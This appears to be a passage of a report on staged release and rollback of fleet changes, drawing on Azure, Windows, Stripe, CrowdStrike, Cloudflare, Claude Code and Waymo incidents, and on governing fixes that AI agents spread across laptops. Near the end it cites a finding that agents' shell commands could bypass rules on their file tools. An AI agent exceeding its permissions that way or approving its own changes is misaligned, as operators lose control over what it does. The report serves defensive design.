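Checking results repeatedly can also produce false reassurance, which may be the greater danger when a company is eager to promote a fix. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) simulates a check that should certify an updated model only if its rate of unwanted changes is below 2%. The true rate was exactly 2%, so every certificate was an error. Calculating a standard bound once, after 20,000 samples, produced a certificate in 4.4% of runs. Recalculating it after every five samples and stopping at the first favourable result produced one in 33.2% of runs, typically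 after 1,275 samples. Two sequential methods produced certificates in 3.3% and 0.05% of runs. An administrator who checks a pilot every morning and releases the fix as soon as the results look good raises the risk of a false pass in the same way.

The chance of at least one error also grows with each release. If each harmful fix has a 5% chance of passing the test, the chance that at least one of 20 harmful fixes passes is 64%. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) addresses this problem for robot policies that are trained in simulation and promoted only after passing tests on real data. It sets one error budget for the system's whole life and divides it between tests in shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which add up to 1. With a budget of 5%, the first test may wrongly promote a policy 2.5% of the time and the tenth only 0.045% of the time.

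The number of devices needed grows slowly as the tests get stricter. To show that a failure rate is below 1%, the first test in this sequence needs 368 devices without a failure and the tenth needs 766. The paper's own method, Dejavu, saves data by reusing a test's observations after it refuses a policy. After it promotes a policy, it passes the error allowance on to the next test.

### Gandalf: finding the change that caused a fault

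When several changes are under way at once, noticing a fault is only the start. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Gandalf*, describe the service that Microsoft built to watch releases across Azure, where more than 300 took place each day and about 45% of machine clusters received several in a day. Gandalf works in three steps:

1. It forecasts how often each kind of fault should occur, using the previous 30 days, and looks for counts more than four standard deviations from the forecast.
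2. It works out which release to blame. A fault counts as a vote against each change that the machine had received before it, and as a veto in favour of each change that arrived after it.
3. It estimates the damage from the number of machines, clusters and customers affected, and stops the release if the damage is large enough.

For each release, Gandalf adds up w × log((P − B + 1)/(B + 1)) over four time windows, where P is the number of votes (faults after the change), B is the number of vetoes (faults before it) and w is the window's weight. The weights are 8 for faults within an hour of the change, 4 within a day, 2 within three days and 1 for the whole period since. With 40 faults after a change and none before it, the logarithm is 3.7. With 40 after and 30 before, it is −1.0, because the machines were already failing. Gandalf also rules out the release as the cause if it accounts for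 less than 80% of the machines with the fault. This rule improved accuracy a great deal, since changes made at about the same time are hard to tell apart by timing alone.

In eight months of use during 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in the software on Azure's host machines, and 92.4% of its alarms there were correct. It blocked 99.2% of suspicious releases before they reached production. Li, Cheng and colleagues also report that it caught 100% of bad releases, but they mean only that none caused a high-impact outage, so smaller problems may have got through.

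The paper's figure of 99.8% for Azure's management services needs correcting. Over more than 1,200 regional releases, Gandalf raised 39 alarms, two of them false, and missed two real problems. It therefore caught 37 of 39 real problems, or 94.9%. The 99.8% seems to be the share of all releases without a miss. These results are old, and Microsoft's *Azure AIOps*, slides for a 2024 university course, gives only rough later figures of thousands of tickets a year and releases about four times as fast as before.

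The most common problems Gandalf caught included updates that engineers had tested on the newest hardware or software but that were incompatible with older versions in the fleet. In one case, an update for network cards missed one hardware revision. The affected machines ran an old version of the card's built-in software with a new driver, and crashed between 24 and 72 hours later.

The votes depend on a complete record of changes. One faulty update deleted a folder but caused no trouble at the time. When a customer's later update tried to use the folder, Gandalf attributed the failure to that update instead. On laptops whose agents make their own repairs, such mistakes would be common unless each agent logged every lasting change and when it was made. Even a correct alarm may not stop a release. One team bypassed an alarm it considered irrelevant, and changed its mind only when Gandalf raised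 the same alarm in the next environment, where customers also reported problems.

### Windows updates: which PCs go first

Azure's engineers know their machines well, but Microsoft's Windows team has to update hundreds of millions of PCs with millions of possible drivers, each of which may be on only a few machines. In 2018, the Windows team began using machine learning on a large scale to choose which PCs to update first. Microsoft's *AI powers Windows 10 April 2018 Update rollout* (2018) reports that the update reached 250 million devices in less than half the time its predecessor took.

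*Using machine learning to improve the Windows 10 update experience* (Ramesh and Stephenson, 2019) describes how Microsoft decides which PCs get an update next. Early adopters get it first, and Microsoft trains a set of models on data about their PCs' hardware, drivers and programs. Each model predicts one kind of trouble, such as a crash or an automatic uninstall. The PCs predicted to update without trouble get the update next. The team retrains the models every day, so a PC that looked risky can move up the queue once developers have fixed the problem.

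PCs chosen this way had fewer than half as many automatic uninstalls as the baseline, half as many serious crashes and a fifth as many driver problems. One would expect much of this difference from choosing the easy cases. Suppose an update fails on 20% of a difficult tenth of PCs and on 1% of the others. Releasing it to PCs at random would give a failure rate of 2.9%, while releasing the same update only to the easier PCs would give a rate of 1%. Owners benefit from this selection only if Microsoft fixes the remaining problems before the difficult tenth gets the update.

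This ordering makes it harder for a pilot to show where a change fails. A company that sent its VPN fix first to the laptops most likely to do well would learn very little about the branch office. Ramesh and Stephenson partly address this by measuring saturation, their term for the share of different components, drivers and programs that has already appeared on updated PCs. Continuous training normally begins when saturation passes 60%, which still leaves up to 40% of the variety unseen. A company with a small fleet can do better by first testing a pilot group chosen by type, then using predictions only to order the rest.

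When a driver or combination of features fails much more often than average, Microsoft places a safeguard hold, which stops the update from going to PCs that have it. In Ramesh and Stephenson's example, PCs with one pattern failed 82% of the time, compared with about 3% overall. A hold narrows the scope of a change without withdrawing it. Microsoft offers the update again after issuing a fix and verifying it on an affected device. Administrators can opt out of the holds, but Microsoft warns in its documentation that this exposes devices to known problems.

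Microsoft's *Safeguard holds with Windows Update for Business deployment service* explains that the company looks for patterns of failure in PCs that no IT department manages, and uses them to protect PCs that an IT department does manage. This works for a faulty sound driver found in both homes and offices. It helps less with a company's own VPN program, because few home PCs have it.

### Stripe's automatic rollbacks

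Stripe (2023) reported that it made 5,978 staged deployments of its core payments software in 2022, and that 1,100 of them (18%) failed its criteria and rolled back automatically. As paddo points out, Stripe did not say how many of the 1,100 were false alarms. Earlier testing may have missed faults in nearly one release in five, or the checks may have been so sensitive that most of the rollbacks were false alarms.

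Stripe checks each release against 55,000 metrics, which probably produces some false alarms. If each metric had a one in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, a harmless release would set off an average of 55. To keep the chance of any false alarm near 5%, each metric's threshold would have to allow only about a one in a million chance, and the system would then miss small but real declines.

Stripe can tolerate false alarms because its rollbacks cause little disruption. When something looks wrong, it takes the machines with the new code out of service and sends their traffic to machines with the old code, and customers may notice nothing. Stripe's *Opening remarks and product keynote* reports that in 2025 the company's critical services were available 99.9996% of the time, which amounts to about two minutes of downtime in the year, while it merged well over 1,000 code changes a day. No other machine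 can take over the work of an employee's laptop, so each false alarm interrupts somebody, and each real one requires a repair on that machine.

How sensitive the alarm should be also depends on how urgent the change is. In 2018, Azure had to protect millions of machines from the Meltdown and Spectre processor flaws. Gandalf's engineers couldn't risk missing a fault and didn't want to slow the release, so they set Gandalf to catch nearly everything. They accepted more false alarms because enough people were available to investigate them.

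### Slow and silent harm

Each stage has to last longer than the harm takes to appear. Suppose a company releases a fix to 30 laptops on Monday, 300 on Tuesday, 2,000 on Wednesday and all 10,000 on Thursday, and the fix breaks 5% of laptops after 48 hours. On Wednesday one or two of the first 30 fail, which may not attract attention. By Thursday about 15 have failed, but every laptop has the fix and about 500 will fail in total. With three days between stages, the company would probably see the first failures while only 30 laptops had the fix.

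Nobody knows the right waiting time in advance, so Gandalf runs two checks. The fast one covers the hour before and after each change, when most catastrophic failures occur, and the slower one covers 30 days. The slower check found the network-card crashes described above. A release can go ahead on the fast check's result and still be stopped later if the slower check finds a problem.

Harm that builds up over time is easier to catch early if some devices fail sooner than others. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (2026) analyses a real release whose software gradually used up memory, crashing some devices within minutes and others only after hours. Many sequential tests for such data assume that the new version multiplies the risk of a crash by the same factor at every moment, which is wrong when memory is slowly filling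 up. The paper's method doesn't need this assumption. It detected the increase in crashes almost immediately from the devices that failed first, which would have been impossible if every device had taken a month to fail.

Some harm, such as a disabled certificate check, produces no signal, so waiting longer doesn't help. The company has to test for it directly, for example by setting up a server with a false certificate and confirming that the pilot laptops refuse to connect.

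A change may also cause harm where nobody is looking. A new DNS entry could restore the VPN but stop the printers from working. Changes at Meta similarly damaged other teams' services, so KL and colleagues use past correlations to infer which services depend on each other, and run those services' checks too. For the VPN script, the company would want to monitor at least printing, shared files and internal websites.

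Missing data is especially suspect when a fix affects the network, because a laptop that has lost its connection can't report the problem. If 280 of 300 pilot laptops report success and 20 report nothing, the failure rate could be anything from zero to 6.7%, but a dashboard that counts only the replies will show zero. Meta's checks let the engineer specify what happens when data is missing. A sensible rule for the VPN script would count each laptop as a failure until it reports, allowing for the number of laptops that are normally switched off.

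The quality of an agent's work may decline, and ordinary metrics don't measure it. paddo gives the example of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. A change to its instructions passed several weeks of internal tests but made the code it wrote worse, and users' complaints revealed the problem. Releasing such a change to 5% of users for six hours would have achieved little.

Conditions can also change during the release. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) warns that when a new model is a response to shifting data, the shift may have corrupted the model, and the comparison takes place while the data is still changing. Suppose an agent learns during a network outage that the VPN works only through a backup server. A pilot on the same day will confirm this on every laptop. Once the outage is over, the lesson sends 10,000 laptops to a server built for a few hundred. An unchanged comparison group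 doesn't reveal this in advance, because the fix is better while the outage lasts, so the company would have to repeat the comparison afterwards.

### Restoring a version and repairing its effects

Rollback restores the old version but does not undo what the new version did while it was running. Repairing the resulting state is a separate task.

| What the change did | What rollback achieves | What is left to repair |
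|---|---|---|
| Installed a newer VPN program, which converted the configuration file | The old program is back | The old program can't read the converted file |
| Deleted certificates that it judged unused | No further deletions | Someone has to restore or reissue the certificates |
| Emailed users to tell them to reset their passwords | No further emails | Users need a correction, and some have already reset them |
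| Added a lesson to the agents' shared memory | The lesson is gone | Other lessons and skills may rely on it |

The problem in the first row is familiar from databases. An engineer who deletes a column that the old software reads can't roll back to that software. paddo recommends adding the new structure first and keeping the old one working until nobody expects to need it. The VPN script could similarly write its new entry to a second file and leave the original in place. For sent messages and transferred money, the only remedy is a further corrective action, and it is best to write that action before the release.

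Restoring the previous version is sometimes the wrong fix. If the company finds that the VPN script causes failures in the branch office and rolls it back everywhere, the 300 laptops that needed the repair will again have the address of the retired DNS server. The company should instead undo the change in the branch office and keep it on the 300 laptops, which is possible only if it recorded which laptops had which problem.

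Before each release, Stripe checks that it can safely undo the change. A company could go further by running the new version on 300 pilot laptops for a week, then rolling back 30 of them even though nothing is wrong. This would reveal a configuration file that the old version can't read, which an immediate test on a clean machine might miss.

Laptops that are switched off cause a different problem. If the company withdraws a script from 2,000 laptops and 8% of them are off that day, 160 keep it, and some may still run it when their owners return from holiday. Each laptop could check that the script is still approved before running it, but this script is meant for laptops with a broken connection, which may be unable to check. An approval that expires after a week is a reasonable compromise. A laptop could also undo the change automatically if it cannot contact the company's server within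 ten minutes. Network engineers use the same method when they reconfigure a distant router and risk locking themselves out.

Adaptations that build on an earlier lesson are the hardest to roll back. Once the shared memory contains the lesson "when the VPN fails, replace the DNS entry", one agent may write a skill that starts with this step, and another may change a timeout to a value that makes sense only with the new server. Removing the original lesson leaves both changes in place. They may then fail, or they may continue to apply the withdrawn advice.

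To find what else a withdrawn lesson has affected, the company needs a record of what each adaptation came from. *MindMemOS* (2026), a memory system from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, keeps such a record. During quiet periods it merges duplicate memories and resolves contradictions, and it links every merged memory to the entries it came from. It also keeps successive versions in chronological order. An engineer could follow the links forwards from the withdrawn lesson to list everything that drew on it.

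Every memory on the list needs rechecking, but not necessarily deleting. A memory that agents merged from one bad lesson and three good ones may still be correct, and deleting it would lose the good ones. Rebuilding it from the three good lessons is safer, if the system still has them. Links between memories also don't cover what agents did because of a memory, such as changing the timeout on somebody's laptop. Finding those changes requires a log that records which skill or memory the agent was using when it made each one.

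Any script that repairs these leftovers is itself a change to a fleet that is now more mixed than before. Some laptops never had the bad fix, some had it for a day, and some had it for two weeks and then received further changes. A repair that works for the second group may not work for the third, so the company has to pilot it on both.

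## Incident reports: changes that spread too far or too slowly

Staged release protects a fleet only from changes that go through the stages. CrowdStrike, a security company, and Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for a large share of the world's websites, both released new software versions in stages. Both also sent small data updates by a faster route, and updates sent that way caused each company's worst failure in years.

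### The fast route around the checks

CrowdStrike's Falcon program runs on customers' computers and watches for signs of an attack. New versions went first to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Rules for detecting new kinds of attack came separately, as data files, and even customers who stayed two versions behind got each new file immediately. According to CRN's *CrowdStrike Exec*, a senior vice president told the US Congress that CrowdStrike sends out 10 to 12 of these rule updates a day and used to handle them differently from code.

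On 19 July 2024 at 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike sent out a rule file that crashed Windows computers running recent versions of Falcon. It withdrew the file 78 minutes later (CrowdStrike, *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)*, 2024). By then the file had disabled more than 8.5 million devices (Teiss, *CrowdStrike Implements Changes Following July Outage Incident*).

The underlying fault was nearly five months old. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces it to a new type of rule whose definition listed 21 inputs, although the program supplied only 20. In the tests, and in the four rules of this type that CrowdStrike released in March and April, the 21st input could have any value, so the program never tried to read it. One of the July rules required a particular value for that input, so the program tried to read an input that didn't exist, and Windows crashed. An automatic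 checker had passed the rule because the checker was also written to expect 21 inputs.

CrowdStrike's review lists the four earlier successes among the reasons for releasing the July rules. Those successes provided no evidence about the 21st input, however many computers they covered. Similarly, if a VPN script has repaired 2,000 laptops but none of them was in the branch office, those repairs don't show whether it works there.

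Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each request to a website comes from a bot. Every five minutes, a database query built a file listing the model's features, and the file went automatically to every machine in the network. Cloudflare (2025) explains that on 18 November 2025 its engineers changed the database's permissions, which made the query return duplicate entries. The file normally listed about 60 features, but the new one exceeded the traffic software's limit of 200. The software couldn't handle the error and failed, and customers' websites were returning errors within 25 minutes of the permission change.

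Cloudflare had checked files from its customers more strictly than files it generated itself, and one of its first remedies was to check its own files just as strictly. An agent's adaptation also comes from inside the organisation, so engineers may be tempted to trust it as Cloudflare had trusted its own files.

The permission change reached one part of the database at a time, but the file went everywhere at once, so the gradual rollout did not limit how far the fault spread. It also made the fault harder to diagnose, because each new file was good or bad depending on which part of the database had built it. The network therefore recovered and failed again every few minutes, and the engineers at first suspected an attack. They restored an earlier file at 14:30, three hours after the first errors, and the last services recovered at 17:06.

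Cloudflare was running two versions of its traffic software at the time. The bad file made the newer version return errors. The older version kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so customers who used the scores to block bots also blocked real visitors. A check that counted only errors would have missed the fault in the older version.

Less than three weeks later, Cloudflare failed again in the same way. To protect customers from a newly discovered flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites, it changed a security tool, and the change reached the whole network in seconds. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026), this cut off 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes.

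Both companies have since extended staged release to these updates. CrowdStrike sends rule files to successively larger groups of computers. Its *One Year Later* (2025) adds that customers can set different schedules for test machines and critical ones, or lock a machine to one version of the rules. Cloudflare built a system called Snapstone, which releases configuration changes gradually, monitors their effects and automatically reverses harmful changes. If the traffic software can't read a new file, it should now keep using the old one. Cloudflare announced in May 2026 that it had finished this work.

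If an organisation stages only its software releases, most of what an agent learns would take the fast, unstaged route. A setting, a skill or a memory entry is a small piece of data, and a release system would handle it much more like one of CrowdStrike's rule files than like a new version of Falcon.

### Releases that passed every check

Azure Front Door, Microsoft's service for directing internet traffic to its customers' applications, did put configuration changes through stages. On 29 October 2025 a faulty change passed all of them. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025), in *Azure Front Door*, describe the sequence:

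1. Two versions of the management software processed a series of customer changes and together produced data that the traffic servers couldn't handle safely.
2. The data went to a few test sites and then to successively larger groups. The servers loaded it without trouble, so every health check passed.
3. Once the release was complete, the system saved the new configuration as its "last known good" copy, the one it would use for a rollback.
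4. A clean-up process, which ran only after the servers had loaded the data, then hit another fault and crashed them around the world.

Microsoft had designed these releases to reach the whole world in 5 to 10 minutes, so a delayed fault had little time to appear in the early stages. The saved copy also contained the configuration that caused the crash, so an automatic rollback would have restored it.

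Servers had to reload hundreds of thousands of configurations from scratch, which took about four and a half hours. InfoQ (2025) reports that the whole disruption lasted nearly nine hours and affected services including Microsoft 365 and Xbox Live. Microsoft then blocked customers' configuration changes until 5 November while it added safeguards, so customers had to wait a week to make even harmless or useful changes.

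Earlier that month, the same protection system had caught a different faulty change. Engineers then bypassed the system while cleaning up the affected records by hand, and the fault spread to sites in Europe and Africa. Microsoft has since changed its tools and procedures so that clean-up work must go through the same stages as everything else.

It also made the servers finish all their processing, including clean-up, before they report a change as healthy, so any fault of this kind should appear within ten seconds at each stage. Engineers can return to any earlier good configuration, not only the latest. By December 2025 a change took about 45 minutes to reach the whole network, several times as long as before. Microsoft hoped to shorten this once it had another safeguard in place.

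That safeguard, which Microsoft calls Food Taster, is a separate process on each server. It handles no customer traffic and loads every change before the server's other processes, which use the change only if it loads successfully. This suits a mixed fleet because each device tests the change under its own conditions, whereas a pilot tests it on other devices. A laptop could similarly try a new DNS entry in a second VPN profile and keep the working profile until the new one connects.

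A decline in the quality of an agent's work is harder to recognise than a server crash. The change to Claude Code's instructions that paddo cites was one of three that caused trouble in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, gives the history of each.

| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | Why testing didn't stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
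| Lower default reasoning effort, to shorten long waits | 4 March | 7 April | Tests showed slightly weaker results, which Anthropic accepted in return for speed |
| Clearing old reasoning when a user returned to an idle session; a bug repeated this at every turn | 26 March | 10 April | It affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce |
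| An instruction to keep answers short | 16 April | 20 April | The original tests showed no decline, but a broader set later showed a 3% drop |

The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Early complaints were hard to tell apart from the usual variation in feedback. Small declines are also hard to detect in tests. Suppose the 3% drop meant that an agent completed 67% of tasks instead of 70%. If each version were tested on 500 tasks, two equally good versions would differ by at least three percentage points in about 30% of comparisons.

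Anthropic misjudged what users wanted when it lowered the default effort, and no test of correctness would have revealed the mistake. Users could switch back to high effort, and Anthropic made the option more visible, but most stayed with the new default. A company that sets a default for its fleet therefore decides for most users, even if each of them can change it.

Anthropic's staff had often used a different version of Claude Code from the public one, so they were a poor pilot group. The company said more of them would use the public version. It also promised to test every change to Claude Code's instructions on each model separately, to confine model-specific instructions to the model they were written for, and to release any change that might reduce quality more gradually. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) criticised Anthropic for leaving users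 without an explanation for seven weeks, during which many assumed the problem was their own. Users who blame themselves are less likely to report a fault, and Anthropic says users' reports enabled it to find these faults.

### Withdrawing a change and restoring the devices

CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file in 78 minutes, but computers that had already crashed couldn't start Windows properly to receive the correction. People had to repair many of them by hand. It took until 29 July, ten days later, for about 99% of the usual number of Windows computers to be back online with Falcon running.

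Falcon can now detect that a computer is crashing repeatedly and switch itself into a safe mode. Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025) describes Quick Machine Recovery, released in August 2025, which lets Microsoft send a repair to PCs that can't start Windows. In November 2025, Microsoft began previewing a feature that returns a PC to its exact state at an earlier time. Such a restore would also undo any good repair that an agent had made since then, the same drawback that Waghmare and Sufi found with saved files.

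Other changes are meant to prevent such crashes or limit their damage. Microsoft (2025) now requires makers of security products to release updates gradually and monitor their effects. It has also begun moving antivirus programs out of the kernel, the core of Windows, where a fault can stop the whole computer. Outside the kernel, a bug like CrowdStrike's should crash only the antivirus program. CrowdStrike plans to evaluate this arrangement, but says access to the kernel remains critical for security.

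Cloudflare had a different problem on 20 February 2026, when a change stopped partway through and left its customers in different states. As part of the safety programme that followed the earlier outages, Cloudflare had automated the removal of blocks of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted on its network. The new program was meant to request only the blocks awaiting removal, but it left a value in the request blank, so it received the full list of blocks and began deleting them all.

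*Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) reports that an engineer stopped the program after 50 minutes, when it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks. Withdrawing them all at that pace would have taken more than three hours, so the program's slowness limited the damage even though no health check controlled it. Cloudflare plans to add an automatic stop for any process that makes changes too quickly or too widely.

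Restoring the blocks took more than four additional hours. About 800 only needed Cloudflare or the customer to announce them to the internet again. For roughly 300 others, the program had also removed the settings that linked them to Cloudflare's services, so engineers had to send those settings to every machine in the network again.

Cloudflare had tested the steps a customer would take to remove a block, but not a program removing blocks without a customer's request. A company could leave a similar gap by giving its agents a tool designed for technicians. A technician who asked for three devices and got 10,000 would probably notice, but an agent or a script might carry on.

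### Waymo: one fix for every city

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, owns all the cars it had to repair and can update them remotely, so a fleet-wide fix is about as easy as it can be. The software release that caused its problem with school buses reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025 and changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. The cars already had a feature that made them move if they were in the way of a bus. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out. The fault came from combining the new predictions with the existing feature, just as the fault in Qin and colleagues' work came from combining robot skills that had been trained separately.

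Waymo's recall report to the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025), dates the first known event to 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October. On 30 October Waymo decided not to wait for its next regular release, and between 5 and 17 November it sent the fix to all 3,067 cars in stages. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

The fix did not end the violations in Austin, Texas. According to The Robot Report, the school district there counted 19 incidents that autumn, five of them after Waymo had assured it that updates would solve the problem. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) dates those five to November, so some may have involved cars that did not yet have the fix. Two more incidents happened in January 2026, and a missing fix can't explain those.

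On 12 January, the car stopped for the bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the United States. The November fix was meant to keep stopped cars from moving too soon, but this time the same violation had a different cause, a person's wrong answer, which the fix couldn't correct.

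In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. The fix may still have reduced the rate of violations, because the faulty release had been in wide use for about two months before the fix, whereas nearly a year passed between the fix and the inquiry. Even excluding the summer holidays, the cars could have committed far fewer violations per week after the fix and still have produced most of the incidents in that period. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026), although not every violation leads to a citation.

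No published figures show whether the fix worked in every city. Schools in Atlanta recorded six violations, but the published total doesn't separate incidents before the fix from those after it. Differences in monitoring would also complicate a comparison between cities. The Austin bus had exterior cameras that record cars passing its stop arms, and in a city whose buses lack them, the same violation might go unrecorded.

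Austin's school district had also asked Waymo to stop driving at times when children were getting on and off buses. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, NHTSA official Topka (2025) asked Waymo whether it had done so or planned to. Narrowing the conditions in which cars may drive can reduce harm before anyone has a fix. In 2026, after finding that its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated the cars' maps while its engineers developed a permanent remedy. All the affected cars had the interim update by 20 April, according to the NHTSA notice.

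### The cost of delay

An organisation that withholds a fix can usually send it later, but damage may occur in the meantime. WannaCry, a program that encrypted files and demanded payment to restore them, spread around the world on 12 May 2017 through a flaw in Windows. Microsoft had released a patch for supported versions 59 days earlier. The patch still fixed the flaw when installed after the attack, but it did not recover the encrypted files.

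England's National Health Service was among the best-documented victims. The UK's National Audit Office reported in October 2017 that the attack had disrupted at least 81 of the 236 NHS trusts, which run hospitals and similar services, and had led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments. Most of the infected NHS computers ran Windows 7, for which the patch was available. The NHS's central IT body had told trusts in March and April to install it, but the Department of Health had no formal way to find out whether they had, or how many computers still lacked it. A security researcher stopped the spread by registering a web address that the program looked up before encrypting anything. In 2018 the government announced that it would move NHS organisations to Windows 10.

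Careful testing doesn't explain a delay of 59 days. Microsoft releases new versions of Azure Front Door's own software in stages over two to three weeks. At that pace, an organisation that started on the day the patch came out would have finished by 4 April, more than five weeks before the attack. The main danger is a release that never finishes, for example because some devices are always switched off or an administrator keeps postponing the restart.

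In Waymo's recent recall, at least 56 days passed between the first known event and the completion of the fix. The 12 citations fell between 25 September and 14 November. Finding the cause and developing a fix took much of that time. The staged release added 12 days, and the last citation came three days before the release ended. The report does not record whether that car already had the fix, so we cannot calculate from it how many violations a faster release would have prevented.

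The right speed for releasing a fix depends on how quickly harm accumulates on devices without it. Suppose a security patch has a 1% chance of disabling every laptop that receives it, and a three-day pilot would reveal this. Releasing the patch to 10,000 laptops at once would disable 100 on average. If attackers break into 0.1% of unpatched laptops a day, they would break into about 30 during the pilot, so the pilot is worthwhile. At 1% a day, they would break into about 300, so three days is too long to wait.

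Even then, the company should still run a short pilot. At 1% a day, it would lose about two laptops during a 30-minute pilot. CrowdStrike's file crashed computers almost immediately, so a pilot of that length would very probably have stopped it. To catch slower faults, the company can keep watching the first laptops after releasing an urgent patch to the rest. The calculation also treats 100 expected failures as equal to 100 certain ones. A company that couldn't function with all its laptops disabled on the same morning should give that outcome more weight than the calculation does.

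### From engineers' changes to agents' fixes

None of these incidents began with a fix that an AI agent worked out on one device and that then spread to others. Cloudflare's feature file comes closest, because software generated it for a machine-learning model and sent it to the whole network without anyone's approval. But the file was faulty because engineers had changed a database, not because the model had learned something false.

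The cases are still good evidence about how changes spread, because a release system handles a bad file the same way whether a person or an agent wrote it. They provide no evidence about how often agents' fixes are wrong or whether agents on different devices would make the same mistakes. Agents could make diagnosis harder. Anthropic needed weeks to separate the effects of three overlapping changes, and 10,000 agents each adapting their own laptop could make far more than three changes in a day. But an agent that still works after a bad update might repair its own device, whereas the computers that crashed because of CrowdStrike's file could not repair themselves.

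Incidents that start with an agent's fix may also be hard to recognise in public reports, because a report of a "configuration error" can omit who or what proposed the configuration. Coding agents already start many deployments at companies such as Vercel, so they have probably produced some faulty releases, although changing a website's code is different from generalising a repair learned on one machine.

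Published reports greatly over-represent large failures. CrowdStrike releases 10 to 12 rule updates a day, or about 4,000 a year, and almost all of the public discussion concerns one of them. Stripe reports its automatic rollbacks only as a yearly total. Faulty changes that stop at the test sites rarely lead to a public report, so we can't use incident reports to estimate what share of changes cause harm, or conclude from Azure's outage that staged release doesn't work.

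The organisations also choose which incidents to count and what to promise about their fixes. Waymo counted citations in its recall report, while the Austin school district counted every violation it documented and reached a higher number in one city than Waymo reported for its whole fleet. Cloudflare's claim that its new safeguards would have prevented its 2025 outages is plausible but hard to verify, because those outages won't recur in the same form.

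Fixes that an organisation wrongly withholds are the least likely to appear in any report. WannaCry became famous because the delay in patching ended in a worldwide attack. But if a useful VPN repair stays on one laptop, nobody writes an incident report about the few hours that each of the other 299 people loses.

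## Who may contribute, approve and stop a shared change

In several of these incidents, the people affected by a change had little power over it, as CrowdStrike's customers and Austin's school district found. A company that shares its agents' fixes needs to decide in advance who may contribute, approve and stop them, because there is little time to decide once a bad fix is spreading.

### Dividing up the decisions

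Someone has to contribute a fix, approve it for other devices, refuse it on a device it doesn't suit, and halt it if it does harm. Five parties could take part: the device's agent, its user, a central service that collects and distributes fixes, the fleet's operator (here, the company's IT department) and the software's maker. This is one reasonable division for the VPN script:

| Party | Contribute | Approve | Refuse on one device | Halt |
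|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Yes, with a record of the repair | No, it would be judging its own work | Yes, if a local test fails | On its own laptop |
| User | Can report a problem | No | Can postpone for a limited time | Can raise an alarm |
| Central service | Can combine similar fixes | Only within limits set beforehand | No | Yes, if the pilot goes badly |
| Operator | Yes | Yes, for its own fleet | Can exempt a device | Yes, for the whole fleet |
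| VPN program's maker | Yes | For its own software | Can list unsupported versions | Can withdraw its own release |

More parties can halt a fix than can approve one, because a mistaken halt usually only delays the fix. But an attacker able to halt updates could keep a security patch off the fleet. A halt by anyone except the operator could therefore expire after a day unless the operator confirms it.

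The system also has to enforce these permissions. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 36 agent systems and 51 papers, and recommends separating the part that decides what a skill may do from the part that enforces the decision. Applying this design to two existing agents showed that shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) could bypass the rules on an agent's file tools. The paper also recommends a separate acceptance step for any lasting change to a skill, since the change can reach other users. In the eight systems it compares in detail, the weakest part was recording what skills did and using those records to improve them, so approvers may have little evidence for judging a change.

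### Central approval, local refusal and automatic promotion

A company could have a person approve every shared fix, let each agent decide whether to accept one, or promote fixes automatically within limits that a person has set.

| Arrangement | Speed | Local knowledge | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central approval | Hours or days, longer if requests pile up | Only what the reports contain | A named person approved the fix |
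| Local autonomy with a right to refuse | Immediate on some devices, never on others | Good, since the agent can test its own laptop | Spread over thousands of small decisions |
| Automatic promotion within limits | Minutes or hours | Only what the limits require agents to check | Whoever set the limits |

Central approval gives one person a view of the whole fleet and responsibility for the result. Mike McNeil, who runs the device-management company Fleet, told SecurityBrief Asia that version control and human review must come before AI gets more responsibility. Similarly, *Debian's AI Vote Bets on Accountability Instead of a Ban* (Smith, 2026) reports that the volunteers who maintain Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, allow AI-written contributions but hold the person who submits the code responsible for reviewing and testing it. An agent can't take that responsibility, so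 a person would have to take it for the agent's fix.

If each of 10,000 agents proposed one lasting change a week and each review took five minutes, the company would need about 21 full-time reviewers. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) warns that reviewers under time pressure may simply approve whatever they see. Combining duplicates would greatly reduce the work, since 300 versions of one VPN repair need only one review.

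Local autonomy uses facts that a central reviewer doesn't have. An agent in the branch office can test whether the proposed DNS server finds the office's printers, and refuse the fix if it doesn't. If 200 laptops refuse the fix and all of them are in one office, the company also learns, without breaking anything, that the fix doesn't apply there.

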